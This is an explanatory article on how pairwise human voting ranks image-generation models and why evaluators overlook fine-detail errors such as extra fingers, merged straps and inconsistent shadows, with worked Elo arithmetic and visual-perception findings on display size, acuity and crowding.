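# Errors that evaluators miss in generated images, and how they distort side-by-side model comparisons

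## How side-by-side comparisons rank image models

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers and buyers rank these models largely by side-by-side comparison, in which an evaluator sees two images, usually made from the same prompt by different models, and picks one. The evaluator may be a volunteer on a public website, a paid crowd worker or an expert. A statistical formula turns many picks into one score per model, and the scores determine the ranking.

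Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Arena*, built a public site where people vote on image and video models, because automatic quality measures often fail to capture what satisfies users. Voters choose between two pictures, rather than marking each out of ten, because a large crowd is unlikely to share one grading scale, but anyone can say which of two pictures they prefer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave this reason in *Chatbot Arena*. Their site for comparing text models had some 90,000 voters and became the template for the image sites.

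### One vote, from prompt to leaderboard

Chatbot Arena has since become a company, Arena, with a leaderboard for image models. Arena's *How It Works* lays out the steps. A visitor types a prompt, say "a woman hailing a taxi in the rain", and two models each produce an image. The visitor sees both images and votes, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, so that a famous name cannot sway the result.

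Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a more controlled version. The firm writes its own prompts and replaces some of them every month. It screens evaluators before they vote, randomizes which image goes on the left, and serves every image at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Evaluators must view each image for a minimum time before voting, and short hints direct their attention to what the prompt is meant to test.

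Some sites also let the evaluator decline to choose. Jiang and colleagues offer four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and both are bad. The usual ranking formula handles only wins and losses, so analysts generally count a tie as half a win for each side. This can change a model's score substantially. In one test in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), MOSS-Image had 293 wins, 100 ties and 64 losses, which gives it 75.1% of the votes if ties are split and 82% if they are left out.

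There is no standard way to count "both are bad" votes. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* counts them as ties, while *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), an analysis of Arena's votes on text models, discards them. Both methods lose information, because this option may be an evaluator's only way to report that both images have something wrong with them. Once the vote is counted as half a win for each model, it can't be distinguished from a vote by someone who saw no difference.

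The operator filters the votes before computing scores. Arena removes about 15% of its text-to-image prompts as noise, such as requests for a video or a written résumé. It also drops duplicate votes, votes where the model's identity leaked, and votes from people who appear to vote arbitrarily. None of these filters tests whether a voter saw what was in the picture. A model also needs enough votes for its score to stabilize. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires at least 1,000, while Alibaba's arena requires 10,000 comparisons per model, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026).

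### The Bradley-Terry formula and Elo points

The formula in general use is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\xi_i$ and assumes that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_i - \xi_j)}}$$

If two models are equally strong, each has a one-half chance of winning. To fit the formula, a computer searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths affect the predicted chances, so whoever runs a leaderboard has to fix one point on the scale. Artificial Analysis sets FLUX.2 [dev] at 1,000 and measures the other models from there. A score of 1,250 on its leaderboard therefore doesn't necessarily represent the same strength as 1,250 on Arena's.

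Most sites publish the result in Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess. The curve is the same and only the units change:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

One unit of $\xi$ equals $400/\ln 10$, or about 174 Elo points. Turned round, the formula gives the lead that corresponds to a share $p$ of the votes:

$$R_i - R_j = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose model A and model B meet 1,000 times and A wins 570 votes, or 57%. The odds are 0.57/0.43, about 1.326. The base-10 logarithm of that is 0.1224, and 400 times 0.1224 is 49. So A leads B by about 49 points. Other leads convert as follows:

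| Lead in Elo points | Expected share of votes for the leader |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 49 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Small leads matter most in practice because models near the top of a leaderboard tend to have similar scores. In the Art category of Arena (2026), the top two models were 4 points apart on 29 November.

The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that nobody has compared. If A leads B by 49 points and B leads C by 49, then A should beat C in about 64% of votes. This makes it practical to rank dozens of models, because evaluators don't have to compare every pair. However, each model gets only a single number, which can't show that A wins on lighting and loses on hands.

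The name "Elo" can mislead because Chatbot Arena no longer uses the chess method it refers to. Early versions of the site used that method, which adjusts both players' scores after every game, so the final scores depend on the order of the games. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by LMSYS, the group that founded the site, explains why it dropped the method. Chess players improve or decline over a career, so their recent games deserve more weight. Most AI models stay the same after release, and the site has the full record of votes, so it can fit all the votes at once with the Bradley-Terry model while keeping the chess scale for the scores.

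### What a confidence interval covers

Leaderboards usually print a confidence interval beside each score, such as ±8, nearly always at the 95% level. The score depends partly on chance, including which prompts came up, which image the model produced, and who voted. A second batch of votes collected in the same way would give a slightly different score, and the interval estimates how much the score would vary.

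One common way to calculate it is the bootstrap. The analyst draws votes at random from the original set, putting each one back, until the sample is as large as that set, then refits the scores and repeats the process. *RSI Arena* (2026), a ranking of text models, does this 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

More votes narrow the interval. For A's 57% over 1,000 votes, the interval on the lead runs from roughly 27 to 71 points. With 10,000 votes and the same 57%, it would run from about 42 to 56. Arena uses the intervals to calculate a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

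These calculations assume that votes are independent. Artificial Analysis warns that its intervals may be slightly too narrow if votes from the same evaluator or on the same prompt are correlated, and the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* does not adjust for such correlation either. If one person who never looks at hands casts forty votes, they count as forty independent opinions. Outsiders cannot always correct for this. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* points out that the data Arena releases do not identify voters.

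A bias that all evaluators share is more serious, because collecting more votes won't average it out. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has an example from May 2026. In votes from a new kind of battle, started inside ordinary chat sessions, people favoured the model on the left. Arena added a term for this preference to the Bradley-Terry fit on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

Arena could account for position bias because it knew which model had been on the left. Nobody has a comparable record of the errors that evaluators overlooked. Shuffling the sides keeps one model from benefiting from the favoured position, but it doesn't correct for missed errors, because an error stays with the model that made it. If the pictures are too small for evaluators to see a sixth finger, a model that draws six fingers loses no votes for it. Another 9,000 votes would narrow the confidence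 interval around that model's score without correcting the score.

### Fine-detail errors and the noticing rate

A sixth finger is a fine-detail error, a local mistake in a generated image that a person can miss at a glance. The most useful list of error types, which has five categories, comes from *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), a study of pictures of people from three 2024 image generators. The researchers based the list on earlier research, online discussions and images they generated themselves, then revised it after a large experiment in which visitors to a website tried to tell generated images from photographs.

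| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Bodies and faces | In a group of people, one woman has an abnormally long neck |
| Stylistic | The look of the whole image, or a mismatch between its parts | A woman's skin looks like wax |
| Functional | Objects, how people hold them, and small details such as buckles or lettering | A backpack strap merges into a denim jacket |
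| Physical | Shadows, reflections and perspective | Shadows in one scene fall in different directions |
| Sociocultural | Customs, dress and history | Ukrainian servicemen wear white shirts and hats that are not usually part of the uniform |

Garbled text belongs with the functional errors, which is not where most people would look for it.

Kamali and colleagues list signs that an image was generated, but a sign may not make the image worse, so the list needs some care when used to compare models. Their stylistic category includes pictures that are too cinematic or too perfect, like a professional photoshoot. An evaluator asked to pick the better picture may well count that as a merit. Some errors also depend on the prompt. A selfie with a bear is on the list as a sociocultural implausibility, but it is not an error if the user asked for one. The errors also vary in size. Waxy skin can cover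 half the frame, whereas the backpack strap may occupy a few dozen pixels.

A companion guide, *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), notes that many generated images look real at first but that a second look often reveals mistakes. The noticing rate is the share of the errors present that an evaluator sees under given conditions, and the miss rate is the share the evaluator doesn't see. If a tester plants one known error in each of 50 images and shows all of them to 20 evaluators, there are 1,000 chances to notice an error. If the evaluators correctly point out 620, the noticing rate is 62% and the miss rate is 38%.

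The noticing rate depends heavily on the conditions. The same 20 people might find far fewer errors on a phone, with three seconds per picture, or without being told to look, so a rate reported without its conditions is almost meaningless. Calculating the rate also requires a count of the errors that were there to be found, and an ordinary vote provides neither that count nor any indication of what the evaluator saw.

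An evaluator can notice an error such as the merged strap and still prefer the picture. A person can also tell from a general impression that an image is generated, without noticing any specific error.

In the earlier example of the woman hailing a taxi, Model A's picture has wet streets full of reflected light, but the raised hand has a sixth finger. Model B's picture is flatter, but the hand is correct. An evaluator who notices the extra finger can weigh it against the light and may choose either picture. An evaluator who misses it compares a beautiful street with a dull one, or perhaps compares the faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people tend to pick the image with the more attractive face. If both evaluators choose A, the Bradley-Terry fit counts their votes as identical wins, even though only one of them took the error into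 account.

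## Which errors people notice

People miss some kinds of errors more often than others. Much of the evidence comes from the website experiment behind the five-category list, in which Kamali and colleagues collected 749,828 responses from 50,444 people in 2024. Visitors judged one image at a time as real or generated and did not vote on which model was better, so the results bear on side-by-side comparisons only indirectly.

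### The real-or-generated experiment

The main phase had 37,568 participants and used 149 real photographs and 450 images generated with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The researchers generated more than 3,000 images and kept ones that did not look generated at first glance, so the set was harder to judge than a random sample of the models' output. After each answer, the site showed participants whether the image was real or generated.

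After a participant had responded to five images, the site randomly showed each later image for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or with no time limit. The participant saw the limit before clicking to reveal the image. Because the limits were random, the differences below can't come from keener people choosing to look longer.

| Display time | Accuracy on generated images | Generated images identified below chance |
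|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| No limit | about 82% | 17% |

On real photographs, accuracy also rose from 72% at one second to 77% at five, but then levelled off. It kept rising only on generated images, which makes sense if people spend the extra seconds searching for mistakes. For some pictures the gain was very large. Accuracy on one rose from 27% at one second to 70% at 20 seconds, and on another from 44% to 82%.

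Kamali and colleagues describe the last column in one place as the share of images identified below chance, and in another as the share that people misjudged at rates consistent with guessing. The second description is more plausible, so the column is best read as the share of images on which people did no better than guessing. If people had really scored under 50% on 43% of the images at one second, they would have had to average about 89% on the other 57% to bring the overall figure up to 72%. An average that high is hard to believe, because the researchers had already removed every image that people identified more than 90% of the time.

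### Hands, straps and skin

The researchers compared types of error in the 218 images that participants had identified less than 80% of the time. Four researchers independently listed the errors in each image, and colleagues reviewed the lists. Participants could also leave a comment explaining why they thought an image was generated. The researchers used a language model, GPT-3.5, to sort the 34,675 comments by the kind of error mentioned.

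| Error type | Annotated images that have it | Comments that mention it | Accuracy at 1 second | Accuracy at 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 58.7% | 21% | 55% | 60% |
| Anatomical | 51.4% | 61% | 59% | 63% |
| Stylistic | 39.0% | 30% | 60% | 63% |
| Physical | 9.2% | 15% | – | – |
| Sociocultural | 5.5% | 4% | – | – |

Functional errors, such as the strap that merges into the jacket, were the hardest to catch at a glance. Between one second and unlimited viewing, accuracy improved by 18% for images with functional errors and by 11% for images with anatomical or stylistic ones. Kamali and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points or relative gains, but relative gains fit their other numbers better. A relative gain of 18% would take the functional images from 55% to about 65%, close to their overall average of 64.1%, and the anatomical images would end at about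 65% or 66%. If the gains are relative, people who can look for as long as they like are nearly as accurate on images with functional errors as on images with anatomical ones.

The researchers suggest two reasons. Functional errors are often in parts of the picture other than the main subject, and spotting them takes some familiarity with the object. Everyone knows what a hand looks like, but someone who has never held a tennis racket may not know how tight the strings should be. In one of their examples, which shows a lopsided racket with slack strings and a glitchy pattern on the player's shirt, only 54% of answers identified the image as generated. The figure was 84% for a picture of three students with malformed fingers.

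Averaged over all display times, accuracy was almost the same for the three main types of error, at 64.1% for functional, 65% for anatomical and 64.9% for stylistic errors. This is partly because a typical image had more than one type of error (the shares in the table add up to 164%), and its accuracy counted towards each of them. If a bad hand gave away a picture that also had a merged strap, the correct answer counted towards the strap's error type too. The types differed more in the spread of their scores. Nearly a third of the images with functional errors (32.8%) had an accuracy between 40% and 60%, close to guessing, compared with 21.4% of those with anatomical errors and 22.4% of those with stylistic ones.

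The gap is much wider in the comments. The annotators found functional errors in more images than any other type, yet only about a fifth of comments mentioned one, while three-fifths mentioned anatomy. Some of this gap is probably real, but the two columns cover different sets of images. The annotators worked only on the 218 harder images, whereas the comments covered the whole set, including images that were easy because a face or hand was badly wrong. Commenting was also optional, and someone who noticed both a fused finger and a crooked buckle may well mention only the finger. So although the comments are good evidence of what people find convincing, they are weaker evidence of what people overlook.

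### Why accuracy is not a noticing rate

At one second, participants also called 28% of the real photographs generated, so some of their correct answers on generated images must have been lucky guesses. The 72% at one second therefore can't be treated as a noticing rate, or the remaining 28% as a miss rate.

A simple correction assumes that someone who sees nothing suspicious in a generated image answers "generated" just as often as they would for a real photograph. Let $h$ be the share of generated images that people call generated, $f$ the share of real photographs that they call generated, and $s$ the share of generated images in which they see some sign. Then

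$$h = s + (1-s)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{h-f}{1-f}$$

At one second this gives (0.72 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or 61%. The figure rises to 70% at five seconds, with $h$ at 0.77 and $f$ at 0.23, and to 77% at 20 seconds if $f$ stays at 0.23. The assumption is crude because real photographs can also contain odd-looking things, but these estimates show how much of the raw accuracy may be luck.

Even the corrected figure counts images rather than errors. Suppose a picture has a malformed hand, a merged strap and a garbled shop sign. A participant who notices only the hand and answers correctly scores 100% for that image, despite missing two of the three errors. A participant who notices none of them but answers correctly because the skin looks too smooth also scores 100%.

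Side-by-side voting makes errors harder to notice than this experiment did in some ways and easier in others. Participants in the experiment knew that their job was to catch generated images, and they got feedback after every answer. A voter who wants the prettier taxi picture has less reason to inspect the hand, and may spend only a few seconds on the pair. But leaderboards show whatever the model produces, without hand-picking, and errors in those images are easier to see. Kamali and colleagues checked this in a second phase. They took 39 of their hand-picked images, generated at least 11 new ones from each prompt, and showed all 482. The hand-picked images were harder to identify as generated than 84% of the new ones.

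The participants had also chosen to visit the site, presumably because the subject interested them, and the researchers did not record their age or occupation. The absolute percentages are therefore of little use to someone running a comparison today. The order of the error types is more likely to carry over, because it depends on where the error is and how well people know the object, not on the task or a particular model.

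### Portraits from newer generators

The best measurements on newer generators cover only portraits. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026. Each person judged whether 20 portraits were real or AI-generated. The portraits were drawn from 70 real photographs and 140 copies that ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 made of the same faces in July 2025. The average participant got 85.2% right.

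Participants in the 2024 experiment identified only 72.7% of generated portraits. Kamali and colleagues picked images to deceive and threw out the obvious ones, while Kim and Kim had the generators recreate particular photographs. The two sets of pictures differ too much for the rise to be good evidence that people have become sharper or that generators have become worse.

Kim and Kim's questions about method are more informative. After the test, participants ticked the cues they had used, most often a painting-like appearance, texture, and feeling or intuition. Among the 1,330 people on phones, these three were among the few cues associated with better scores after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the other cues. People who relied on texture scored 4.0 percentage points higher, those who looked for a painted appearance 2.4 points, and those who went by intuition 1.9. Among the 334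 people on computers, a much smaller group, no cue had a reliable effect.

Texture and painterliness are properties of a whole surface, and intuition isn't tied to any part of the picture, so high accuracy on these portraits is weak evidence that people would notice a mismatched earring. As generators make fewer gross mistakes, real-or-generated tests may increasingly measure sensitivity to an image's overall look, which is a poor substitute for measuring how often people notice errors in fine details.

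Portraits from ChatGPT-4o were also harder to identify than those from Imagen 3, and participants spent longer on them. If the same holds for visible errors, evaluators will miss a larger share of the mistakes from the model whose mistakes are subtler, which will bias the comparison in its favor.

The portraits evidently contained usable signs that many people missed. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that can read images on 198 of the same portraits. One of them, Claude Fable 5, identified all 132 generated portraits, while people had caught 84.7%. It also called 22.7% of the real photographs generated, but it still scored well ahead of adults in their twenties on a measure that corrects for a tendency to call images generated. These results don't show whether someone choosing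 a picture would count the signs as errors.

### Where people point

Asking people to mark what they see is a more direct method. In *AI-Generated Images*, Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) showed generated pictures to 100 people aged 18 to 50 and asked them to click on one or two places with traces of AI generation, then explain the choice in writing. The 52 images came from DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion XL, Midjourney 5 and 6, and Flux.1, most of which are old by now.

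Participants selected a person about 70% of the time, and when they did, they focused on the face and hands. They clicked on the background less often when the picture contained a person, and focused even more on the face if that person was alone or a celebrity. This fits the pattern in the 2024 comments. Evaluators are probably more likely to miss a garbled shop sign when a woman is standing in front of it than when the street is empty, because they will be looking at her.

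The clicks show which regions people search first, but they are limited evidence of which errors people notice. Nobody had listed the errors in these images beforehand, so there is no way to tell whether people clicked on hands because hands attract the eye or because the hands were wrong. Participants had at most two clicks each, so they could not report a third error. They also knew that every image was generated, so they had to click somewhere.

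In some settings, people cite other errors more often than anatomical ones. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members debate whether photos and videos are genuine, and anyone who says "AI" must give a reason. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, used language models to sort 10,745 such comments, nearly all from May 2025 onwards. Among comments that named a visible detail, 25.6% cited rendering faults such as blurring and warping, 22.0% cited odd backgrounds or impossible scenes, and only 12.8% cited anatomy.

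Newer models may draw better hands, but the drop from 61% to 12.8% is weak evidence of this, because the forum also covers videos, animals and landscapes, while the 2024 images all showed people. The sorting was also unreliable for this category. The language models kept filing bad fingers under rendering faults, and a separate step that Elmas added to fix this helped only a little. The forum does show that people with time to inspect an image will talk about its background, which hurried visitors to a test site seldom mention.

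### Looking at an error without seeing it

People don't notice everything they look at, which makes it matter more that they look at the face first. In a classic demonstration, *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) inserted a small picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked radiologists to search the scans for nodules. Most of the radiologists failed to report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

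Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, tried something similar with AI-edited photographs. Software made four versions of each of 60 photographs, replacing one object in each version. The edit was either small (5 to 10% of the image) or large (25 to 40%), and the new object either suited the scene or did not. In one photograph, the small edits turned a dog into a cat or a toaster, and the large edits turned a bed into an ottoman or a surfboard. An automatic check rejected badly drawn edits, so that an unsuitable object would stand out only because it did not suit the scene. Then 59 people judged whether each photograph had been modified, while a webcam tracked their eyes.

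How much people looked at an edit depended largely on its size. Small edited regions received about 16% of viewing time and large ones 60%. An implausible object did not measurably change how much people looked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would answer correctly. Among people who had looked at the edited region, it cut the odds of a miss by nearly half.

Participants looked at the edited region in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials with an edited picture, or 81%. The analysis of response times, which used only correct answers, covers 841 trials, which suggests that participants answered correctly in about 49% of trials. The gap between these percentages is an estimate, because webcam eye tracking is imprecise and a glance can land on a large region by accident. Some participants may also have noticed an edited object, such as the toaster on the bed, but thought it was part of the original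 scene.

An evaluator comparing two models has to find errors much smaller than Deng's edits. In an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a finger 20 pixels wide and 60 long covers about 0.1% of the area, so even Deng's small edits were more than forty times as large. Some errors of that size are too small or too crowded by other details for the eye to resolve. Deng's result suggests that whether people notice the rest depends mostly on how plausible they look. An extra finger looks plausible because it has ordinary skin and sits where fingers belong. A strap that merges into denim looks plausible because each end looks normal.

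People still miss many edits when they have more time. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people from ten countries judged single images at their own pace, without distractions. They correctly identified 63.8% of the locally edited images and 71.6% of the real ones. After the same correction for guessing as before, this means they saw a sign of editing in only about half of the edited images. Editing software also leaves faint traces outside the edited area. When the researchers restored the original pixels there, accuracy on edited images fell to 56.2%, and the corrected figure to about 39%. Apparently, people had sometimes been responding to the rest of the image rather than to the edit itself.

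### Shadows and reflections

Lighting errors are unusual in that people can look straight at them for as long as they like without noticing anything wrong. *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes* (Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha, 2005) studied this with groups of objects in which one was lit from a different direction. Earlier research had found that such an object was easy to spot, but it had used identical objects in identical positions, so the odd one also had a visibly different pattern of light and dark. Without that regularity, people found the odd object very hard to pick out. They also found it very hard to spot inconsistent lighting in photographs of real scenes that had been altered.

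Their explanation is that the visual system works out the direction of light one object at a time and doesn't check whether the directions match across the scene. A face lit from the left looks fine, and so does the wall behind it lit from the right. A viewer has to compare the two deliberately to see the contradiction.

Farid and Bravo (2010), in *Image Forensic Analyses That Elude the Human Visual System*, found people similarly poor at judging the geometry of shadows, reflections and perspective. These follow rules simple enough to check with a ruler. A line drawn from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that casts it leads to the light source. If the light comes from the sun or a single lamp, all such lines in a picture must meet at one point, often outside the frame, or run parallel. For a flat mirror, the lines that join objects to their reflections must likewise converge.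 A picture can break these rules badly and still look natural, because people don't trace the lines when they look at it.

People nevertheless believe they can judge light. Osińska, Kortas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images vs. Real Photographs*, showed 24 pictures to 36 people for ten seconds each and later asked for their reasons. For faces, cars and buildings, participants cited lighting, shadows or reflections both as reasons for calling an image real and as reasons for calling one generated. The sample was small, and some of the faces came from an older type of generator, but the Reddit comments are consistent with this result. Elmas found that 53.4% of commenters who cited lighting or geometry concluded that the item was AI-generated, compared with 53.1% of all commenters and 66.3% of those who cited anatomy.

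The 2024 experiment may well have undercounted physical errors, therefore. Its annotators recorded them in only 20 of the 218 images, too few for a separate accuracy score. But annotators have the same visual system as everyone else, and nothing suggests that they tested shadows with ruled lines. Participants' comments mentioned physical errors more often (15%) than the annotators found them (9%), but some of those comments were probably false alarms, since people readily cite lighting for either verdict.

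A buyer will therefore learn almost nothing from a side-by-side comparison about how well two models handle light. For many purposes, such as advertising, this hardly matters, because customers won't notice errors in the shadows either. But an architect who wants to know where the afternoon sun will fall needs a different test.

### Counting fingers

A hand with six fingers has the wrong number of parts, and people can reliably judge number at a glance only when it is small. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons tested this on himself by tossing beans into a box and estimating their number at a glance. In *The Power of Numerical Discrimination* he reported no mistakes with three or four beans. He was wrong about one time in twenty with five beans and nearly one time in five with six. Psychologists now call the instant, reliable recognition of up to about four items subitizing, a term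 Kaufman and colleagues introduced in 1949. Beyond that range people estimate or count, and counting takes roughly a quarter to a third of a second for each additional item.

A normal hand has four fingers in a row and a thumb set apart. An extra finger usually makes five in a row, one more than people can reliably count at a glance. Most evaluators also have no reason to count, since a hand is recognizable from its outline. These experiments used beans and dots, so applying them to fingers is an inference, and the familiar shape of a hand may make the extra finger easier to notice. The 84% accuracy on the picture of the three students shows that bad fingers can be conspicuous, at least when they are malformed. An extra finger on a well-drawn hand is harder to notice because only the number of fingers is wrong.

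## Choosing image size and viewing distance

An evaluator can count the fingers on a hand only if they can see them as separate, which depends on how large the hand appears and whether the evaluator is looking at it. The designer of a comparison can set how large the hand appears through image size and viewing distance, but can only influence where the evaluator looks.

### The size calculation

The relevant measure is visual angle, the size of something as the eye receives it. An object of width $w$ at distance $d$ spans an angle of

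$$\theta = 2\arctan\frac{w}{2d}$$

An image 12 cm wide on a monitor 50 cm away spans 13.7 degrees. If a phone shows two images side by side, each is about 3.2 cm wide and spans 6.1 degrees at 30 cm. The image therefore appears less than half as wide on the phone, even though people hold it closer.

If the raised hand in the taxi picture takes up 5% of the image's width, it spans 0.69 degrees on the monitor and 0.31 on the phone. With six fingers across that width, each has about 7 minutes of arc on the monitor and 3 on the phone (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). For comparison, the letters on the 20/20 line of an eye chart are 5 minutes high, with strokes 1 minute thick.

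Most people can see something 3 arcminutes wide, but to count fingers they have to see the gaps between them. If the dark line between two closed fingers is a fifth as wide as a finger, it spans 1.4 arcminutes on the monitor but only 0.6 on the phone, which is thinner than the strokes of the letters on the 20/20 line of an eye chart.

Many people see better than 20/20, which corresponds to 60 pixels per degree. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, moved a monitor along rails to vary its distance from 18 people and find the finest stripes they could detect. The average limit was 94 pixels per degree, and some people reached 120.

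These figures are too optimistic for planning a comparison. The stripes had nearly the highest possible contrast, which the finest details in photographs rarely have. The line between two fingers, for example, is often just slightly darker skin. The observers were also young (mean age 25.5), and most were students or lab members. Lettering may be easier to see than other fine details at small sizes, because it often has high contrast and the limit for black-and-white text was close to the limit for stripes.

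### When the screen runs out of pixels

A monitor may have too few pixels to show a detail that an evaluator could otherwise see. A 24-inch monitor with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 36 pixels per centimetre, so a 12 cm image on it is about 435 pixels wide. If the original file is 1,024 pixels wide, a finger 8.5 pixels wide shrinks to 3.6 pixels, and the line beside it shrinks from 1.7 pixels to 0.7. The line then blends into the skin, and the evaluator can't see it even by leaning closer.

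Artificial Analysis serves every image at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but evaluators may still not see every pixel. Two such images side by side need 2,048 pixels of width, more than this monitor has. The table compares some common arrangements for a 1,024-pixel image, assuming a phone with 460 pixels per inch.

| Display | Image | Hand | One finger | Pixels across the finger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone at 30 cm, two images, each 3.2 cm wide | 6.1° | 0.31° | 3′ | 4.8 |
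| Phone at 30 cm, one image, 6.5 cm wide | 12.4° | 0.62° | 6′ | 8.5 |
| 24-inch monitor at 50 cm, two images, each 12 cm wide | 13.7° | 0.69° | 7′ | 3.6 |
| 27-inch 4K monitor at 50 cm, two images, each 16 cm wide | 18.2° | 0.92° | 9′ | 8.5 |
| 24-inch monitor at 50 cm, one image, 28 cm wide | 31.3° | 1.6° | 16′ | 8.5 |

A designer can also start from the smallest error that matters. If it takes up a share $q$ of the image's width and should span at least $\alpha$ minutes of arc, the image needs a width of about

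$$W = \frac{d\,\alpha}{3438\,q}$$

where 3,438 is the number of minutes in a radian. Ten minutes is a reasonable minimum for a low-contrast detail that nobody has pointed out, since it is twice the height of a letter that someone with 20/20 vision can just read. That is a rule of thumb, not a measured threshold. For a finger, $q$ is 1/120, so at 50 cm the image should be about 17.5 cm wide. At 30 cm it should be 10.5 cm, wider than an upright phone, so a phone user who sees two images side by side has to zoom in more than threefold.

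Remote evaluators choose their own viewing distance. Leaning back from 50 to 70 cm reduces the finger's visual angle from 7 arcminutes to 5. The designer can at least standardize the physical size of the image. For a demonstration in their paper, Ashraf and colleagues ask readers to zoom until a rectangle on the screen is about as large as a credit card, then view it from 50 cm. The same instructions would work before a voting session. The researchers also built an online calculator for checking a particular screen, according to the University of Cambridge.

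### Crowding

All these figures assume that the evaluator is looking straight at the hand. The fovea, the part of the retina responsible for sharp vision, is about 1.7 degrees across, according to *Challenges to pooling models of crowding* (2019). At 50 cm it covers a spot 1.5 cm wide, and it would take more than 80 such spots to cover a square 12 cm image. People don't look at pictures that thoroughly. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026) explain in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* that people look directly at only a small part of a scene, mostly the things that matter for what they are doing.

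Loss of sharpness is only part of the problem. Ashraf and colleagues found that 10 degrees from the point of gaze, the limit for black-and-white detail had fallen by a factor of 2.3, to about 41 pixels per degree, and the limits for colour detail had fallen almost fivefold. A finger 7 arcminutes wide would still span nearly five pixels at 41 pixels per degree.

Crowding is a bigger problem, because neighbouring shapes away from the point of gaze blend together even when each is large enough to see. Someone looking at a cross can easily identify a single letter A off to one side. If other letters are close to the A, the viewer may see them in the wrong order, miss the A, or see strange shapes made from parts of several letters.

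The rule for how far crowding reaches takes its name from Herman Bouma, who studied it with letters in 1970. Shapes stop interfering with each other once their centres are far enough apart, and that distance grows in proportion to how far they are from the point of gaze:

$$s \approx b\,\varphi$$

Here $\varphi$ is the distance from the point of gaze, $s$ is the spacing needed, and $b$ is a constant. Coates, Ludowici and Chung (2021), in *The generality of the critical spacing for crowded optotypes*, give the usual rule of thumb that $b$ is about one half. Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023), in *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, adjusted for differences in method between laboratories and got lower values of 0.24 in their own data, 0.35 in Bouma's, and an average of 0.30 across five modern studies.

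Suppose the evaluator is looking at the woman's face, and her hand is 30% of the image's width away. On the monitor that distance is 4.1 degrees. With $b$ at 0.30, the fingers would have to be 1.2 degrees apart to avoid crowding, but they are 0.11 degrees apart. On the phone the distance is 1.8 degrees, and the fingers would have to be 0.55 degrees apart but are 0.05 degrees apart. In both cases the fingers are about ten times too close together.

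Enlarging the picture therefore doesn't help an evaluator who keeps looking at the face, because the fingers spread out but also move further from the point of gaze. It helps only an evaluator who looks almost exactly at the hand. By the same formula, the fingers on the monitor are free of crowding only within about 0.4 degrees of the point of gaze. The actual distance may be smaller, because some crowding remains at the centre of vision, where a simple proportion would predict none.

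People can avoid crowding by looking in the right place, if they know where that is. Kurzawski and colleagues had observers keep looking at a central mark and checked this with an eye tracker. In a separate group without the tracker, the measured constant was 40% lower. The researchers concluded that people in this group had sometimes looked towards where they expected letters to appear. Similarly, an evaluator who expects errors in hands will look at the hands, but few people expect errors in a backpack strap.

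Evaluators also can't be relied on to report that they couldn't see something properly. Beatson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the tilt of a striped patch in their peripheral vision. People were more confident in their wrong answers when other patches crowded the striped patch than when it stood alone.

### Right texture, wrong arrangement

An influential theory explains crowding as a kind of compression. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, argues that peripheral vision keeps much useful information about each part of a scene but loses information that certain tasks require. In the best-known version, the visual system divides the scene into overlapping patches that grow with distance from the point of gaze. For each patch it records texture statistics, such as how much contrast there is at each orientation and scale and which edges tend to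 occur together, but not exactly where each edge lies.

Five fingers and six fingers are both rows of soft-edged, skin-coloured stripes that run in roughly the same direction. If the whole hand falls within one patch, the two versions should produce similar statistics because they differ only in arrangement, not texture, and the viewer sees "hand" in both cases. *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* (2021), an experiment with artificial textures, fits this account. Larger patches in peripheral vision made it easier for people to tell two different textures apart, but harder to tell apart two samples of the same texture.

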